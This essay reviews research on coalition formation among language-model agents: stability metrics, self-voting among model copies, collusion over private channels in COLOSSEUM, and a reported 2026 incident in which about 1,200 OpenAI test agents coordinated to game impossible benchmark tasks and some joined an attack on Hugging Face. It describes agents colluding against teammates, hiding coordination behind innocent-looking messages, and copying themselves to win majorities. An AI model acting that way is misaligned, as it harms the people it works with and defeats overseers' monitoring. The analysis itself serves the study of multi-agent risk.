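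Guo and colleagues tested whether a grouping was stable by asking the agents whether they wanted to move. A grouping could therefore count as stable even if an agent would have earned more elsewhere, and by the printed formula this must have happened often. An agent working alone gets between 0.51 and 0.57, while the best possible pair gives each member only 0.19, so all six should work alone. In one episode that the paper presents as a success, a GPT-4 agent left its one-member group to join two others, and its payoff under the formula fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Unless the experiment used a different formula from the printed one, the 73.2% measures how often the agents were content with their groups, not how often they chose well.

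Under the formula, copies also earn more in separate groups. A copy has the same skills as the original, so if it joins the original's group, it adds only a coordination penalty. For the strongest GPT-4 agent, adding a copy would lower the group's value from 0.57 to 0.35, while the two working separately would earn a total of 1.15. A controller who could add agents to this game would therefore gain by making copies and keeping each in its own group.

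### What the guarantees assume

Guo and colleagues prove that a stable grouping exists, and that a computer can find it quickly, under four conditions:

- An agent's payoffs in any two groups are either equal or at least δ apart.
- A move that benefits the mover also raises the total value of all groups.
- Replacing a member with a more skilled one never lowers a group's value.
- Agents reliably recognise the better group whenever the payoffs differ by more than ε, and ε is less than δ/2.

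They acknowledge that the last condition fails in practice, estimating δ/2 at about 0.04 and ε at 0.14 to 0.22, depending on the model. The gap is even smaller in the printed scores, where the strongest GPT-4 agent's payoff differs by only 0.005 between its two possible Claude partners.

A second theorem drops the last condition and gives a minimum probability of stability based on how consistently agents choose. In the experiment, an episode involved about 15 decisions, five of them close. Agents were consistent 86% of the time on close decisions and 98% on easy ones, and about 90% of consistent episodes ended in a stable grouping. The minimum is therefore

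0.86⁵ · 0.98¹⁰ · 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

The observed 73.2% is well above this, but the comparison is a weak test because the 90% comes from the experiment itself and the bound is loose. With a consistency of 64% on close decisions and the other figures unchanged, the bound would guarantee stability only 8% of the time, while agents answering a direct question reached stability 41.8% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that one inconsistent decision doesn't make another more likely. This is probably false for copies of one model, since they tend to share their errors. The bound may still hold, because if inconsistent decisions cluster, more episodes have none.

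### Five copies or ten different models

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) studied agents that had to vote on common rules for a legal problem, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, possibly its own. The agent whose proposal won earned 10 points, and in a tie the agents received 5 points each.

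Hota and Jokinen used ten open models and four legal problems. They ran mixed sessions, with one agent from each model, six times per problem, for 24 runs in all. They also ran one-model sessions, with five copies of a single model, once per model on each problem, for 40 runs in all.

Agents voted for their own proposals more often among copies than in mixed groups. In mixed groups, the share of such votes ranged from 3% for Gemma 3 to 44% for Llama 3. Among copies, it reached 87% for Llama 2, 74% for Qwen3 and 55% for Gemma 2. The table gives the averages for other measures.

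| Measure | Ten different models | Five copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a vote to an earlier supporter | 16% | 45% |
| Changed vote from one round to the next | 72% | 43% |
| Moved into or out of the winning bloc | 39% | 36% |
| Stayed in the bloc after first joining it | 55% | 53% |
| Share of possible voting links used | 11% | 25% |

Self-voting is ambiguous evidence that the copies were rivals, because of how the rounds are scored. If all five agents vote for themselves, the round is a tie and they earn 25 points between them, whereas the group earns 10 if one proposal wins. Copies that cared about their total score would therefore do best by always voting for themselves, as selfish agents might.

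Agents switched between winning blocs about as often in one-model groups as in mixed groups. The rates differed by three percentage points, which is tiny compared with the standard deviation of about 25 points between agents. Hota and Jokinen describe bloc stability as elevated in the one-model groups, but their figure for it is slightly lower there than in the mixed groups.

Some of the other differences come from group size. When each agent casts one vote, a group of ten uses 10 of its 90 possible links between different agents (11%), and a group of five uses 5 of 20 (25%). These are the percentages in the table, so they don't measure how closely copies cooperate. Returned votes are also more likely by chance in a smaller group. An agent voting at random picks any given supporter one time in ten in the mixed groups and one time in five among copies, which explains part of the gap between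 16% and 45%, though probably not all of it.

Win rates in mixed and uniform groups are also hard to compare, because when all five players are copies of one model, a copy wins every round that has a winner. Gemma 3 won 1% of rounds in mixed groups and 19% among its copies, and Hota and Jokinen infer that uniform groups help weaker models. But an average of 19% for each of five players shows only that about 95% of rounds had a winner. For Llama 2 the average was 6%, so only about 30% of rounds had a winner, as one would expect from agents that nearly always voted for themselves.

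Hota and Jokinen applied statistical tests only to the mixed sessions, where the ten models differed significantly in how often they won. DeepSeek-R1 won most often, in 21 of 120 rounds. A one-model session has no differences between models to test. Its five agents also respond to each other's votes, so their 25 decisions aren't independent. Each model had only four one-model sessions, one per legal problem. Even with more sessions, a comparison with the mixed groups couldn't separate the effect of using copies from that of having five members instead of ten.

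### What colluding agents wrote and did

The rules of NomicLaw made the agents competitors, whereas in *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for coalitions inside teams that were supposed to cooperate. Their agents scheduled meetings, divided up software tasks or moved patients and supplies between hospitals. In the main experiment, two members of a team received a private channel. In the *unprompted* runs, the pair had the same instructions as everyone else. In the *prompted* runs, the researchers also told the pair to maximise their combined reward. They tested 19 models on ten random versions of the task, with two runs of each, and compared the results with teams that had no private channel.

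The researchers measured actions by *regret*, the extra reward an agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The *coalition advantage* is the outsiders' average regret minus the pair's, so it rises when the pair gains at the outsiders' expense or makes better use of its own options. A language model also scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

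| Change after adding the private channel | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 |
| Collusion score for messages rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The prompted result is hard to attribute to luck. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 15 or more would rise about 1% of the time. Eleven or more would rise about a third of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of unprompted collusion.

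Even a real increase might reflect harmless coordination, since an extra channel can help two agents work together. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. In one unprompted exchange, an agent told its partner which job it was taking and suggested that they avoid duplicating each other's work. A prompted agent, by contrast, proposed steering the others towards the heavy work of making posters so that it and its partner could avoid it.

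Agents often plotted in their messages but then chose actions that didn't serve the plot, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Across the 19 prompted models, the change in the collusion score had a correlation of −0.14 with the change in coalition advantage, so models that wrote more suspicious messages didn't gain more from them. Some agents also sent messages that looked harmless and then acted in favour of their pair. An observer who reads only the messages will therefore miss some coalitions and overestimate others.

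Agents can fail to carry out a plan because they lack the power to. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims much more reliably than pairs of department agents. Colluders can also get in each other's way. When pairs tried to influence the other agents by claiming authority or offering favours, their regret sometimes more than doubled because both went for the same attractive task. Copies seem especially prone to this, since they are likely to find the same task attractive.

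Most of the teams ran on a single model, so the prompted pairs were usually working against other instances of the same model. Sharing a model did not keep a team united once two members had a different goal, although the researchers had assigned that goal.

### Do models favour their copies?

None of the agents in that audit chose between helping a copy and helping a stranger. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) came closer to testing this with a *public goods game*. In each of 20 rounds, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the players split it equally. With two players, a contributor gets back only 0.8 points for each point put in, so a selfish player keeps everything. But if both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points, compared with 10 if both keep everything.

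Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing another AI agent or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told it to favour the common good, told it to favour its own score, or gave it neither instruction, and ran 100 games for each combination. In a second study they reworded the instructions, stopped repeating them every round, and no longer asked the models for reasons. The table shows how many more points a model contributed per round when it was told it was playing itself.

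| Model | First study, both cooperative | First study, both selfish | Second study, both cooperative | Second study, both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first study, models with selfish instructions gave more to a supposed copy, while those with cooperative instructions gave less. Most of this effect disappeared in the second study. The repeated reminders may have contributed to the effect, since Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on them and once counted seven of them.

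A third study used four real instances of the same model and ran 50 games for each set of instructions. The researchers told all four instances either that they were playing themselves or only that they were playing other AI agents. With cooperative instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing itself, the reverse of the first study's result. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

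These results show that models don't always favour their copies, but leave open why a model might. It might contribute because it cares how its copies do, or because it expects them to make the same choice, in which case contributing benefits even a selfish player. Some models did mention that both players had similar reasoning abilities. Expecting the same choice wouldn't hold a coalition together if one copy received a private offer that the others didn't.

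Results like these can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of agents on the same model played 10,000 prisoner's dilemma games of ten rounds each. Multiplying every penalty by the same number leaves the incentives unchanged, yet it changed how often the five models cooperated, sometimes in opposite directions. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five cooperated more when instructed to be selfish than when instructed to be cooperative. At larger scales, the Claude and Gemini models cooperated more when instructed to be cooperative. A measured preference for copies would therefore need to hold across changes of scale and wording before anyone relied on it.

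### Adding members and leaving together

None of these experiments lets an agent add a member during bargaining. Hota and Jokinen list their fixed pool of agents as a limitation of their study. Researchers have changed the number of agents only between games. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes tests with 4, 8 or 16 agents, similar to those of Guo and colleagues, but combines the results for all sizes into one stability rate. Its theoretical guarantee weakens as agents are added, because each could make an error. If each had a 5% chance of doing so, the guaranteed probability of stability would be at most 80% with four agents and 20% with sixteen.

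Nakamura and colleagues varied the number of colluders in the meeting task. The colluders all repeated the same false claim, for instance that a certain participant was away all week. The other agents' belief in the claim rose with the number of colluders, roughly linearly in most networks. The effect on the schedule was smaller. When each colluder instead spread a false claim about a different participant, the others believed the claims less, but the schedule got worse. A controller who wants one lie believed could therefore gain from extra copies, though the researchers chose the number of colluders before each run.

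Tests of whether agents would leave as a group are just as scarce. Guo and colleagues define *core stability*, which requires that no group would gain by leaving together, but their experiments check only moves by one agent. The difference matters for a clan of copies. Suppose six agents, three of them copies, each earn 10 in a joint group. An agent that leaves alone earns nothing, but the three copies would earn 15 each if they left together. The group passes the test for Nash stability, which considers only moves by one agent, even though the copies would leave.

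*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes the model that comes closest to a bloc exit. A mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise between their positions. The members vote, and a fixed rule decides who moves to a new coalition around the compromise and who stays. If the rule moved everyone once most members approved, a coalition would leave as a bloc. A language model writes the compromises, but the voters are simulated agents that prefer positions close to their own. The process can stop when one coalition contains a majority of all agents, and an agent able to copy itself could reach that majority without persuading anyone.

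The council with 4, 3 and 2 votes would make a simple experiment. If C had three instances, the pairs that form would show whether agents choose partners by vote totals or by which coalitions are possible. Letting C decide during the talks whether to start another instance would test whether it takes the risk of exclusion into account. Running A and C on the same model would test whether A favours its copies.

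### 1,200 agents with a common aim

The largest known case of cooperation between agents occurred outside research on coalitions. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing separately began to cooperate, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents ran on one internal OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one agent, with its computing budget running low, passed its work to a successor with a larger budget, which then assigned jobs to others. Some agents gave up their own runs to gather information for the group.

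The agents had different tasks from the same benchmark, but many of the tasks were impossible, and a general way to get a passing score would have helped every agent given one of these. An agent that cared only about its own score therefore had a good reason to cooperate. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the sacrifices, since an agent whose run has ended gains nothing from what the others learn. But the agents who organised the work looked for volunteers with little budget or little chance of success left, and one volunteer reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". For such an agent, a slight concern for the others would have been enough reason to volunteer. The agents may also have cooperated out of habit, because OpenAI had trained some to collaborate in certain cases.

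It's unclear from the incident whether a shared model or a shared aim held the group together, since nearly all the agents had both. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined, so sharing a model wasn't required. Some agents with identical tasks formed their own teams, but they also had the most useful information for each other.

Riker's size principle didn't apply, because one agent's pass took nothing away from another. The group grew as OpenAI launched more batches of agents, making it a rare case of a coalition whose possible members changed while it worked. But the agents didn't launch the newcomers themselves, and none gained a vote or a larger share when they joined.
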